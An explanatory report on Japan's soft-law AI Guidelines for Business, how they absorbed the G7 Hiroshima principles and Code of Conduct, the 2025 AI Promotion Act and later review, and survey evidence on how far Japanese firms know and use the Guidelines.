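# Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

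## What are the AI Guidelines for Business, and what legal force do they have?

The AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン) are official guidance on how companies and public bodies in Japan should develop, supply and use artificial intelligence. They are soft law, meaning that they are not binding and carry no penalty of their own. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) write them jointly. The first edition appeared in April 2024, and the current one, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), dates from 31 March 2026. The Guidelines are the main domestic text through which Japan asks its companies to follow the principles on advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process.

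That process began in May 2023 at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, held under Japan's presidency, where the leaders decided to study international rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or program code. In October 2023 the G7 issued eleven guiding principles for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, and a Code of Conduct that spells out actions under them. In December the G7 completed a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses AI and added a twelfth. All of this is voluntary. Japanese officials were drafting the Guidelines in the same months, and the preface to MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024) presents the text as a contribution to the Hiroshima process.

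### Three earlier texts and a consultation

Before 2024, a Japanese company looking for official advice on AI had to consult several documents. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by the METI official Iino (飯野, 2024), sets them out in a timeline. MIC's AI R&D Guidelines of July 2017 listed principles for people developing AI systems, and its AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 did the same for people using them. METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, whose version 1.1 dates from January 2022, set goals for company management and illustrated them with hypothetical cases. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a Cabinet Office statement of values from March 2019, served as the common foundation.

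In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel, published a provisional list of issues in which it called for "guardrails" alongside the promotion of AI. According to MIC and METI's summary, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), the ministries started from that list when they merged and updated the three guidelines. They released a draft in December 2023, took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024.

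The consultation drew 441 comments from 47 companies and organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The ministries, MIC and METI, answered them in the more than one hundred pages of *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* ("Comments on the draft AI Guidelines for Business and our views on them"). Most answers are a stock sentence in which the ministries note the opinion and promise to consider it in future revisions. Several of the changes they made softened the draft. It had told businesses to recognise a responsibility to use AI for the betterment of society; after objections from a group that included the electronics industry association JEITA, businesses need only be "conscious of" doing so. A line telling business users to notify stakeholders when an AI output had contributed to a business decision became one about providing information within reasonable limits. Other changes made the text stricter,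 such as a new warning to business users against improperly entering confidential information into AI services.

The ministries call the Guidelines a "living document". They issued version 1.01 on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). Nagano (永野, 2025), a METI official, said in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that there are about one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule. Each ministry has its own expert group for the updates, and the parent conference of MIC's group approves the changes on MIC's side (MIC, *令和７年度の活動について*, 2026). Version 1.2 was mainly a response to AI agents, which pursue a goal with some autonomy, and physical AI, which acts on the world through machines. Members of the expert groups also doubted that the three business roles still matched reality, and worried that the growing length of the text would put off small firms and local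 governments (MIC and METI, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容*, 2026).

### Structure, roles and principles

The Guidelines come in two volumes. The main text covers what the ministries call the "why" (the kind of society Japan wants) and the "what" (the principles businesses should follow). A separate appendix covers the "how", with commentary on each part, company examples, checklists, worksheets and hypothetical cases involving several businesses (MIC and METI, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要*, 2026). Part 2 of the main text includes the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors, and the appendix chapter for developers includes the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

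Part 2 applies to every business. It starts from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and derives ten common principles from them. Seven concern what each business does on its own account: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The other three are education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation, which businesses should pursue together with government and society. Parts 3, 4 and 5 then add points for three roles:

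- **AI developers** build AI models and systems.
- **AI providers** put AI systems into products, services or business processes and supply them to others.
- **AI business users** use AI systems or services in their own work.

Under the Guidelines, public bodies count as businesses, but private individuals and the people or companies who supply training data do not. The labels can confuse readers of foreign rules because "AI business user" covers many firms that international texts call deployers. Google, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and LY Corporation (LINEヤフー) were among those who pointed out the mismatch in 2024, but the ministries kept the labels.

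One company can hold more than one role. For example, a software firm might license a language model from another company, train it further on insurance claims, and sell the result to insurers as a claims-drafting service. Under version 1.2, the extra training makes the firm an AI developer, because the ministries now include post-training in the developer's role and give fine-tuning as an example. Version 1.0's description of the developer did not include this. The firm is also an AI provider because it builds the tuned model into a service and sells it, so it should read Parts 3 and 4 as well as the common parts.

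As a developer, the firm should gather its claims data properly, check that the data are representative, test for unfair bias, and explain clearly how to use the system safely. As a provider, it should address vulnerabilities in the service and, if it learns of a privacy violation, respond and consider how to prevent another. The insurers, as AI business users, should use the service as the provider intended and, within reason, offer a contact point for questions. The Guidelines are not addressed to the insurers' policyholders, but they include points for businesses to observe on the policyholders' behalf.

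Google and the Asia Internet Coalition Japan (AICJ), an industry group, contested this allocation in 2024. They argued that choosing a suitable pre-trained model before training it further was a provider's job and belonged in Part 4. MIC and METI left it with developers and pointed to a footnote under which providers and business users may fine-tune models too. In practice, companies can work out which guidance applies by starting from the task they are doing. A bank that sees itself only as a customer of AI may have a developer's work to do once it starts adjusting a model.

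Under the risk-based approach, a business estimates how likely and how severe any harm would be, and sets its precautions accordingly. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Guidelines have no official list of high-risk uses. The ministries received a request for one in comments grouped under the names of the software lobby BSA and the AI Governance Association (AIGA), with systems that decide who gets housing, a job, credit or insurance as suggested entries. They took note of the request. When asked a similar question about profiling, they replied that they had not specified risk levels because these depend on the model and the service. This leaves the hardest judgement to the business and gives outsiders little basis for holding it to account.

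### The argument over soft law

The ministries give the same three reasons for soft law in versions 1.0 and 1.2. Japan sees AI as a remedy for a shrinking workforce. Laws take time to write and enforce, while the technology changes quickly. Detailed obligations might also inhibit innovation. The ministries therefore chose to set goals and let businesses decide how to meet them.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The labour shortage is a reason to use AI, but has little bearing on whether guidance or statute should govern it. The speed of change is a reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to avoid a statute that lets officials issue and revise guidance. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed roughly that kind of statute in 2025. The concern about innovation is a prediction, and the preface gives no evidence for it. METI has nonetheless kept to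 this approach. At its expert group's meeting on 5 March 2026, the opening speaker said that Japan's soft-law-based "agile governance" was attracting attention worldwide, according to METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026).

In the 2024 consultation, the ministries attached names to groups of comments, so it is often impossible to tell who made which point. The names on the group favouring soft law include Google, Microsoft Japan, SoftBank, AICJ, JEITA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Japan Deep Learning Association. One comment in that group argued that hard law could discourage development and use in such a fast-moving field, and that Japan should stay cautious about it. The Japan Intellectual Property Association is named both in this group and in one that includes a demand for regulation by law.

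The opposing comments came largely from people whose work or rights AI affects. The demand for "law, not guidelines" is grouped with a call for penalties for copyright infringement, and the commenters listed for that group include a creators' association (クリエイターとAIの未来を考える会) and the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association. Lawyers fighting online piracy and publishers' bodies wanted the law changed to stop developers from knowingly training on pirated copies. The Osaka branch of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of a former outcaste group, asked for sanctions on people who spread AI-generated material that incites discrimination.

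Resonate Law Office (レゾネイト法律事務所) made the most careful case against relying on goodwill. It argued that a company's own checks for bias are not enough, and proposed ways for outsiders to verify them, such as requiring companies to report and publish the results of regular self-reviews. The ministries replied by citing the passage in Part 4 that tells providers to pay attention to bias, which did not address the firm's concern about who verifies the checks.

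One commenter in a group made up of AICJ, Google, JEITA, the Deep Learning Association and individuals said that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as binding in practice, while foreign companies see no duty to comply. If so, voluntary guidelines burden domestic firms more. The commenter wanted softer wording, but the same argument would also support a law that binds everyone equally.

In an interim report of 4 February 2025, two government advisory bodies, the AI Strategy Council and a companion study group, recommended a mild statute that would provide a legal basis for official guidelines and government fact-finding. The Diet committees that examined the resulting bill went slightly further, attaching resolutions that asked the government to consider regulatory measures graded by risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

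### What pressure could a voluntary text exert?

Existing law is the best-documented source of pressure. The Guidelines direct businesses to obey the statutes on personal data, intellectual property and their own sector. When Mitsubishi Electric asked why legal compliance was missing from the ten principles, MIC and METI replied that it ranks above them, as something every business must observe. The legal force comes from those statutes, so the privacy law applies to a firm that leaks customer data through a chatbot whether or not the firm has read the Guidelines.

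There is a documented link between the Guidelines and public purchasing, though it is indirect and came late. On 27 May 2025, a day before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, the government adopted a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. According to MIC and METI, it takes the Guidelines into account. A proposed revision, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), would change its check sheets for procurement and for contracts. Suppliers to the state thus have a commercial reason to care about the themes in the Guidelines. But the procurement guideline contains instructions for officials, and its existence does not show that any supplier lost a bid for departing from the Guidelines.

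The evidence on reputation is weaker. In the preface, the ministries warn that a business whose efforts society judges inadequate may lose opportunities and struggle to maintain its value. This is plausible, but they cite no company to which it happened. The evidence on private contracts is also weak. The appendix has a chapter on contract guidance and METI offers a contract checklist for AI, which shows that officials hoped to work through contracts, but not how often Japanese companies write the Guidelines into theirs. The claim that Japanese firms treat guidance as binding is also an assertion by interested parties, best tested against the survey figures discussed later.

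### What the AI Promotion Act changed

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) became law on 28 May 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles concern the government's own duties. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's article-by-article account, *日本の AI 法制* (2026), Article 7 is in substance the only one addressed to companies. Businesses that develop, supply or use AI must try to make active use of the technology, and must cooperate with national and local government measures. The duty to cooperate is worded more strictly, but neither duty carries a penalty.

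The state mainly gained a mandate to look into problems. Under Article 16, it studies cases in which improper AI use has infringed people's rights, and uses what it learns to give businesses guidance, advice and information. Press reports cited by One Asia Lawyers Group suggest the government might name companies in some cases, which would make the reputational threat more real than it was in 2024. But the Diet committees also asked officials to avoid excessive burdens and disclosure demands.

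Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline in keeping with international norms. The government's AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, adopted it on 19 December 2025. The guideline lists ten elements of proper AI use, which match the Guidelines' ten principles except in order and wording. It also lists five things that businesses and research institutions should pay particular attention to: governance across the AI lifecycle with management involved, transparency, safety, business continuity, and fair treatment of the people whose data they use. It cites the Hiroshima process as a source to draw on. Like the Guidelines, it does not bind businesses.

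| Text | Who issued it | Effect on businesses | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (2025) | The Diet | Duties to try and to cooperate; no penalties | Basic principles and government powers |
| Article 13 guideline (December 2025) | AI Strategic Headquarters | Non-binding | General expectations for all of society |
| The Guidelines, version 1.2 (March 2026) | MIC and METI | Non-binding | Practical detail for each business role |

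One Asia Lawyers Group describes the Act, the Article 13 guideline and the Guidelines as three layers running from the abstract to the practical. It advises companies to take their direction from the first two and their working detail from the Guidelines. The Act did not change the legal status of the Guidelines, which remain a joint publication of two ministries. Of the two guidelines, only the Article 13 guideline, a newer and more general text from the Strategic Headquarters, has a statutory basis.

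The Act also requires a national AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) keeps the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but it also describes the risks as increasingly complex and serious, and commits the government to reviewing its systems, including those under the Act.

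### The review of late 2026

That review moved quickly. On 22 October 2026, *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (Jeong [정], 2026) relayed a Yomiuri newspaper report that the government was considering fines for AI businesses that neglect to guard against cyberattacks or refuse to comply with investigations and corrective orders. According to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the little-known news site 日本時事新聞, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft on 11 November that would require businesses with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures. The draft would also let the state demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

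A week later the group had an outline covering providers, including overseas companies, of high-performance AI that others could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Penalties would apply only to those who fail to report or defy an order, according to the same outlet's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). On 27 November a government AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

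None of this was law by early December 2026. If the Diet passes a bill along these lines, Japan will have binding duties for a small number of powerful systems, but the only AI-specific rules for the insurance-software firm and its customers will probably still be soft law. They may get practical help sooner. Oh-Ebashi (2026), another law firm, noted in July that a user's manual for the Guidelines and a chatbot were under consideration. Version 1.2 was still the latest edition in August. The last two major updates came at the end of March, so the next will most likely come in spring 2027.

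## What did the Guidelines take from the Hiroshima principles and Code?

In October 2023 Japan said it would base its domestic guidelines for business on the new G7 texts, and it soon did. The G7's principles are dated 30 October, and version 1.0 of the guidelines came out less than six months later, according to MIC and METI's summary.

The Guidelines businesses received in April 2024 mostly paraphrased the Hiroshima principles and Code. The ministries did not print the G7's own wording of both texts in the main volume until version 1.2, on 31 March 2026. In the same revision, they weakened the sentence that introduces the Code.

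### Where the two texts sit

The principles are in Part 2 D, and Part 2 is meant for every business. The Code is at the end of Part 3, which is for AI developers. AI providers and AI business users have no equivalent of the Code. In Part 2 D of versions 1.0 and 1.1, the ministries told them to follow the principles "within the appropriate scope" and referred them to Parts 4 and 5 for what that meant.

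The G7 texts also had a less visible influence. A slide in MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists the Hiroshima principles and Code among the foreign and international sources for the ten common principles, along with texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and the United States. A firm that does not work with advanced AI therefore still encounters some of the G7 ideas in Part 2 C, alongside ideas from the other sources.

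### What the G7 asks for

Each of the eleven principles is a single sentence. The G7's Code repeats each one as a heading and lists actions under it. Organisations "should" take some of these actions, "commit to" others, and are only "encouraged" to take the rest.

Two of the actions are about finding faults. Organisations should test their systems during development and before release, and reduce the risks they find (I). After release they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse (II). The G7 encourages them to consider paying bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses responsibly.

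Three are about what an organisation tells other people:

- It should publish a transparency report for each significant new release (III). The report should cover the evaluations it ran, the system's capabilities and limits, the risks to safety and society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.
- It should share information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other organisations and, as appropriate, with public authorities (IV).
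- Where technically feasible, it should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content (VII). The embedded data should identify the service or model, but need not identify the user.

Another three concern how the organisation runs itself. It should adopt, publish and update policies on governance and risk management, and train its staff in them (V). It should protect its servers, data and model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders (VI). It should take care over the data it puts into its AI systems (XI), including by limiting harmful bias, preventing leaks of confidential data and respecting intellectual property. On copyright, the G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards", far short of the law that creators' groups had asked Japan for.

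The remaining three are about priorities: research on reducing risks (VIII), using AI to address problems such as climate change, health and education (IX), and international technical standards (X). An outsider would struggle to show that a company had ignored any of these, because almost every large developer can point to a research project or a seat on a standards committee.

The twelfth principle has no counterpart in the Code. Under it, everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others. They are also encouraged to share information about new risks.

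### One action followed through: testing before release

Under the first principle, organisations should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, both before release and afterwards. The Code is much more specific. Organisations should combine their own tests with independent external ones, run them in secure environments, and repeat them at several checkpoints. They should try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and back all this up with technical documents that they update regularly. They also commit to paying attention to seven kinds of risk, as appropriate:

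1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. offensive cyber capabilities;
3. dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure;
4. models that copy themselves or train other models;
5. harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, for example through disinformation;
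7. chain reactions that could damage a whole city, community or field of activity.

In version 1.0, the ministries reduced this to two points in Part 2 D. Businesses should use varied internal and independent external tests, such as red-teaming, and fix the problems they find. Developers should try to keep data and decisions traceable. Part 3 of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) also told developers to document and update their countermeasures and to work with people from other sectors. Neither passage listed the seven risks, so developers had to look for them in the separate appendix, where the ministries had put the whole Code. The list has been in the main text since March 2026.

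Suppose a Japanese company has trained a large language model and wants to release it under the Code as printed in version 1.2. It would first work out which of the seven risks the model could plausibly pose. Its own staff and an outside team would then try to make the model fail, for instance by asking it for help in growing a pathogen or breaking into a network. They would test it on isolated machines, perhaps once after the main training and again just before launch. The company would record what the testers tried, change the model or add filters, and test again. It would include the red-team results in its transparency report. For practical help, it could use the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the ministries cite in a footnote.

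The company would still have to make the hardest decisions itself: how independent the outside testers must be, what result counts as a failure, and whether a failure should stop the launch. The Code's nearest thing to a standard is that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 does not define.

### What changed in March 2026

Part 2 D hardly changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1. The substantial changes all came in version 1.2, which the ministries compared with 1.1 in two official documents, one in English and one in Japanese.

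| Passage | Version 1.1 (March 2025) | Version 1.2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who Part 2 D addresses | Businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Businesses involved in all AI systems |
| What they should do with the principles | "should comply with" (遵守すべき) | "should act in accordance with" (即した行動をすべき) |
| Text of the principles | The ministries' paraphrase | The G7's wording |
| What advanced developers should do with the Code | "should comply with" (遵守すべき) | "encouraged to refer to" (参照することが望ましい) |
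| Text of the Code in Part 3 | Summary of points not already in Part 2 D | Full text |

The English versions are provisional translations, so the Japanese verbs matter more. The old verb, *junshu* (遵守), is the usual word for obeying laws. The new phrase in Part 2 D, which means roughly "should act in line with", is a little looser but still uses *subeki* (すべき, "should").

For the principles, the 2026 change is also mostly a return to the G7's text, which says the eleven principles should apply to all AI actors "when and as relevant and appropriate". Japan's earlier wording, "should comply with", was firmer, even though the ministries limited it for providers and business users.

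The new sentence about the Code is softer in both languages. *Nozomashii* (望ましい) means "desirable", and it applies only to referring to the Code, which a developer could do without changing anything. The sentence is also weaker than much of the text it introduces, in which organisations "should" publish transparency reports and "commit to" consider the seven risks. Neither version was binding, so no company's legal duties changed, but the ministries now ask less of the most powerful developers than they did in 2025.

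The opening sentence of Part 2 D now covers businesses involved in all AI systems, but the principles below it are still about advanced ones, so the change does less than it seems to. A shop that forecasts its sales with a simple model is now covered, but will find little there that it can apply. The ministries' outline of version 1.2 is also inconsistent about the scope. One slide keeps Part 2 D's old title and lists it under matters related to advanced AI, while a later slide has the new wording about all AI systems.

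### What the paraphrase had lost

Printing the G7's own words corrected several errors, including one about security. Under the Code, developers should store and work with model weights in a secure environment with limited access, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The Part 3 summary in version 1.1 changed this to keeping "work and documents" in a secure environment. The Japanese summary has the same error (作業と文書保管), so it was not introduced in translation. The full Code in the appendix had the right wording, but a security manager who relied on the main volume would not have seen that the weights, the most valuable thing to protect, needed securing.

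Another fault affected only readers of English. In the English version 1.0, the explanatory points under the principles slip out of place from principle VIII onwards:

- The point on safety research, which belongs to VIII, is under VII, on watermarks.
- The advice on human-centred AI and public literacy, which belongs to IX, is under VIII.
- The advice on technical standards, which belongs to X, is under IX.
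- The advice on data quality and bias, which belongs to XI, is under X.
- Under XI, on personal data and intellectual property, there is advice on literacy and new risks, which belongs to XII.

In the Japanese text, each point is under the right principle. The English version 1.1 still had the mistake, so for about two years a foreign subsidiary looking up data protection in Part 2 D would have found a recommendation to educate its staff about disinformation. Version 1.2 no longer includes these points.

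The reprint also has drawbacks. In the old Part 2 D, the ministries had marked which of the ten common principles each Hiroshima principle related to, linking risk testing, for example, to safety and transparency. Those links helped companies fit the G7's requests into a single internal policy, but the ministries removed them along with the paraphrase. The main volume also grew, despite the experts' worry about length, as Part 3 went from about five pages to eight, mainly because of the Code. The text seems to have been copied almost directly from the G7's document, since the English comparison contains stray numerals in mid-sentence ("testing 3 measures") that look like page numbers.

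### Why the ministries revised the text

The ministries' slides of 12 March 2026 list the 2026 revision under six headings: new technology, risks, the business roles, ambiguous terms, ease of use, and developments in AI governance. Most of the new substance came under new technology, including definitions of AI agents and physical AI, warnings about unintended actions and a larger attack surface, and advice to build in human judgement and give agents only the permissions they need. The G7 had already listed tool use and the control of physical systems among the risks to test for in 2023, but the detailed advice is Japan's own.

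The Hiroshima changes came under the last heading, as an update to reflect recent developments. The slides describe them only as changing some of the documents referred to (参照する文書を一部変更). That explains why the G7's text replaced the paraphrase, but not why "should comply with" became "desirable to refer to".

Industry had already asked for softer wording in the 2024 consultation. One comment in a group that included JEITA, AICJ and the AI Governance Association argued that "should" was out of place in soft law, and proposed "it is important to" or "is expected to" instead. MIC and METI responded by rewording only one sentence in the preface. The 2026 wording partly meets the request, but the ministries have not said that the request was the reason for the change.

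The experts did not debate it on the record either. MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of a joint meeting of its expert groups on 12 March, contains a long discussion of AI agents but nothing on the new verbs. Several speakers thought the Guidelines were becoming more important. Hirano (平野), who chairs the AI governance group, said the AI Promotion Act had raised their importance as a set of norms, and a senior MIC official made a similar point.

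Another member, Kozuka (小塚), gave a reason why the wording could matter in court. He said that developers of self-driving cars and similar systems fear liability, which generally depends on negligence. In his view, a developer that had followed socially accepted steps should not be found negligent, and the developers' part of the Guidelines sets out those steps. Hirano agreed that these steps could become the general social standard that judges apply. No one cited a court ruling for this, and Hirano noted that the field has little case law. If the two are right, a claimant would have found it easier to argue from "should comply with the Code" than from "encouraged to refer to" it.

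### What the text leaves open

It is still unclear which systems count as advanced. A footnote in the outline defines them as "the most advanced AI systems", including cutting-edge generative AI and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built). This definition is nearly circular and sets no threshold for computing power, number of users or test results. The systems it covers also change over time, because a model at the cutting edge in October 2023 would be unremarkable now.

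In 2024, a group of commenters that included Google, Microsoft Japan, BSA and LY Corporation asked for a clearer scope. The comments included a request to limit it to the most capable models with a high risk of causing harm, and a question about whether every generative system counted, including older image generators. The ministries replied that they had taken the definition from the Hiroshima process, and that it was meant to cover generative AI and advanced systems still to come. Neither the reply nor version 1.2 sets a precise boundary.

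This ambiguity affects ordinary firms such as the insurance-software firm, which is an AI developer under version 1.2 and whose product is generative AI. On a broad reading of the ministries' reply, the firm should look at the Code, including the passages on nuclear weapons and self-copying models. On a narrow reading, the Code is meant for the company that built the original model. Both readings are reasonable, so the firm has to choose between them.

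Companies also decide for themselves which principles are relevant. Both G7 texts repeatedly use phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", and neither the G7 nor the ministries named anyone to judge what is appropriate. A company can decide, without telling anyone, that its model doesn't need external testing. This flexibility is sensible for a text that covers both a chatbot start-up and a telecoms group, but it also means that two firms can do very different things and both say they follow the Hiroshima principles.

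Companies fill in the checklist in the appendix themselves, and no official checks their answers. The Guidelines come closest to outside scrutiny in a sentence at the end of Part 3, which says that developers who build advanced AI "in compliance with" the Code are expected to take part in HAIP reporting. That sentence was already in version 1.1, when the ministries still said that advanced developers should comply with the Code. Read literally alongside the new wording, it doesn't cover a developer that has only referred to the Code.

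## How far do Japanese firms know and use the Guidelines?

About four in five respondents to MIC's surveys know the Guidelines, and a little under half have used them in managing AI. MIC surveyed members of trade associations with a strong interest in technology, so both shares are probably lower across Japanese business. The evidence that firms have used the Guidelines to write internal rules is also stronger than the evidence that they have changed how they build or sell AI.

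### MIC's two surveys

MIC has run the survey twice by web questionnaire. In October 2024, six months after version 1.0 came out, it sent the questionnaire through three associations: the Japan Deep Learning Association, the IT services association JISA and the Japan Institute of Information Technology. It chose them because it already had ties with them and their members included a fair number of AI developers, providers and business users. A year later it added the AI Governance Association and the ITU Association of Japan, a telecommunications body. The figures below come from MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) and its *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026).

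| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80, from 70 firms | 120, from 112 firms |
| Associations | 3 | 5 |
| Knew the Guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used them company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in AI governance work | 40% | 46% |
| Knew the checklist or worksheet | 54% | Not asked |
| Had used the checklist or worksheet | 9% | Not asked |
| Knew the Hiroshima principles | 29 of 80 | Result not in the summary |
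| Knew no international text on AI governance | 42 of 80 | Result not in the summary |

The percentages are shares of responses, and a few companies submitted more than one. MIC mostly asked respondents about their own department, so a "yes" from a large corporate group may apply to only one department.

After the first survey, MIC also interviewed companies and concluded in *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (2025) that many businesses "know it but cannot use it". Another 33% of respondents had used neither the Guidelines nor their predecessors but planned to, so MIC thought use could spread quickly once it showed firms how. A year later, reported use was only six points higher.

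### What the figures can bear

The rise from 40% to 46% may not be real. With random samples of 80 and 120, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way, so the true change could be a fall. The two-point rise in awareness is even weaker evidence of a real change. The rise in company-wide sharing, from 19% to 35%, is too large to attribute to chance alone, since its margin of error would be about 12 points.

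But the samples were not random, and the second one included members of the AI Governance Association, which companies join because they want to work on AI governance. If 80% of these newcomers shared the Guidelines company-wide, and nothing had changed among members of the original three associations, about 32 newcomers among the 120 responses would account for the entire rise. That number is plausible, because the AI Governance Association had collected 35 responses to its own exercise that April. MIC could settle the question by publishing the 2025 results for the original three associations separately.

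It is also unclear what respondents meant by "use". Ochiai (落合), a member of MIC's expert group, asked about this at a meeting on 16 February 2026. According to MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), an official, Fujimoto (藤本), replied that the survey had not clearly defined the word and had left its meaning partly to respondents. The insurance-software firm could therefore answer "yes" after copying the ten common principles into a staff policy, or after setting up a review that can block a release.

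Ochiai thought the survey might be missing some use of the Guidelines, because security standards for the financial sector include parts of them. A bank that follows those standards may be applying the Guidelines without naming them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the Guidelines changed anything, since such a bank may be acting only on its sector's standards.

In 2024, 63 respondents knew the Guidelines and only 29 knew the G7's Hiroshima principles. At least 34 respondents therefore knew the Guidelines but did not recognise the principles, even though the ministries had included them in the Guidelines. MIC asked about international texts again in 2025, but its summary leaves out the answers, so it is unclear whether recognition has improved.

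MIC's 2024 survey offered the principles as an answer, but not the Code. MIC's surveys also reached few of the companies the Code is for. Only 12 responses in 2024 and 10 in 2025 came from departments that classed themselves as AI developers, and most of those probably do not build the most advanced systems.

### Firms outside the associations

IT and communications services accounted for 61% of responses to the 2024 survey, far more than their share of business at large. In JIPDEC's *企業IT利活用動向調査2026 集計結果* (2026), a survey of 1,107 firms in January 2026, information and communications made up 16.4% of the sample and manufacturing 27.4%. *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (入谷, 2026) reports that only 36% of those firms were using AI at the level of their business. Many of the others may have had little reason to read the Guidelines. IPA's *DX動向2026* (2026), based on a survey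 from April to June, found that AI was spreading but that firms used it mainly to work faster and more efficiently.

Small firms are the biggest gap in the evidence. JIPDEC surveyed only companies with at least 50 employees, and there seems to be no survey of smaller firms about the Guidelines themselves. The nearest evidence is Access Partnership's *AIギャップの解消* (2025), a survey of 210 executives commissioned by the software company Workday. Small organisations were less than half as likely as large ones to feel fully aware of AI's potential benefits, and they knew less about the government's measures to promote AI. Workday has an interest in the subject because it sells AI products, but the findings fit what companies told MIC and suggest that awareness of the Guidelines is well below 80% among small firms.

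Firms that want guidance can also find it elsewhere. An AI study group at JUAS, an association of companies that use IT systems, wrote *生成AI活用ガイドライン* (2026) around about twenty examples from different industries. It builds on an earlier version, which was based on the Japan Deep Learning Association's guidelines for generative AI. In MIC's 2024 survey, 70% of respondents knew of AI guidelines for particular industries or uses, not far below the 79% who knew of the ministries' Guidelines.

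### What firms do with the Guidelines

Firms mostly use the Guidelines to write other documents. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a set of slides for its expert group, counts the commonest uses in the second survey:

- 41 respondents had written or updated internal rules.
- 30 had shared the Guidelines internally as something to refer to.
- 23 had used them to survey AI risks and pick out the important ones.
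- 12 had passed on their content to other businesses or departments.
- 11 had used them in training materials.
- 10 had consulted them for contracts, quality control or similar arrangements with people outside the company or department.

The slides date the survey to 16–31 October, a week before it closed, so these counts may omit late responses.

Some firms gave MIC concrete examples of how they use the Guidelines. One added points from the Guidelines to the risk assessment in its information security system. Another reads the text through with the team at the start of each development project. A third reviews its internal checklist and governance structure whenever the ministries revise the Guidelines. Others hold a study session every quarter or use the text when reviewing contracts.

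These answers only partly support the claim from the 2024 consultation that Japanese companies treat guidelines as binding. Of the 32 respondents who had used the Guidelines by October 2024, 14 had shared them internally as guidelines to comply with. One vendor told MIC it was worried because several customers had demanded compliance. But other respondents said that their staff did not yet see a need to comply, and that many businesses probably gave the text little weight because it had no legal force. Fewer than half of a favourable sample used the Guidelines at all, so the claim is too strong as a general description. MIC can no longer track it directly, because in 2025 it changed "comply with" to "refer to" in the answer about sharing the Guidelines internally.

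In 2025, MIC asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of AI governance that mattered most to them. Security came first with 67 choices, followed by preventing false information (59) and privacy (48). Bias in AI models received 11, and explaining to others how the business follows the principles received 6. The results suggest that firms use the Guidelines mainly to protect themselves, and much less to show outsiders how they behave. Firms may well have good reasons for this order, since a data leak can immediately lose them customers.

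### Rules on paper and conduct in practice

The AI Governance Association has better evidence on the difference between the two. Its members score their own AI governance using the association's tool, which is based partly on the Guidelines. Its director Sakuma (佐久間, 2025) presented the April 2025 results in *AIガバナンスの現在地点とプライバシーガバナンスとの関係*. The 35 responses averaged 2.51 overall. Written rules and organisation each scored above 2.8, while transparency, accountability and technical protection scored low.

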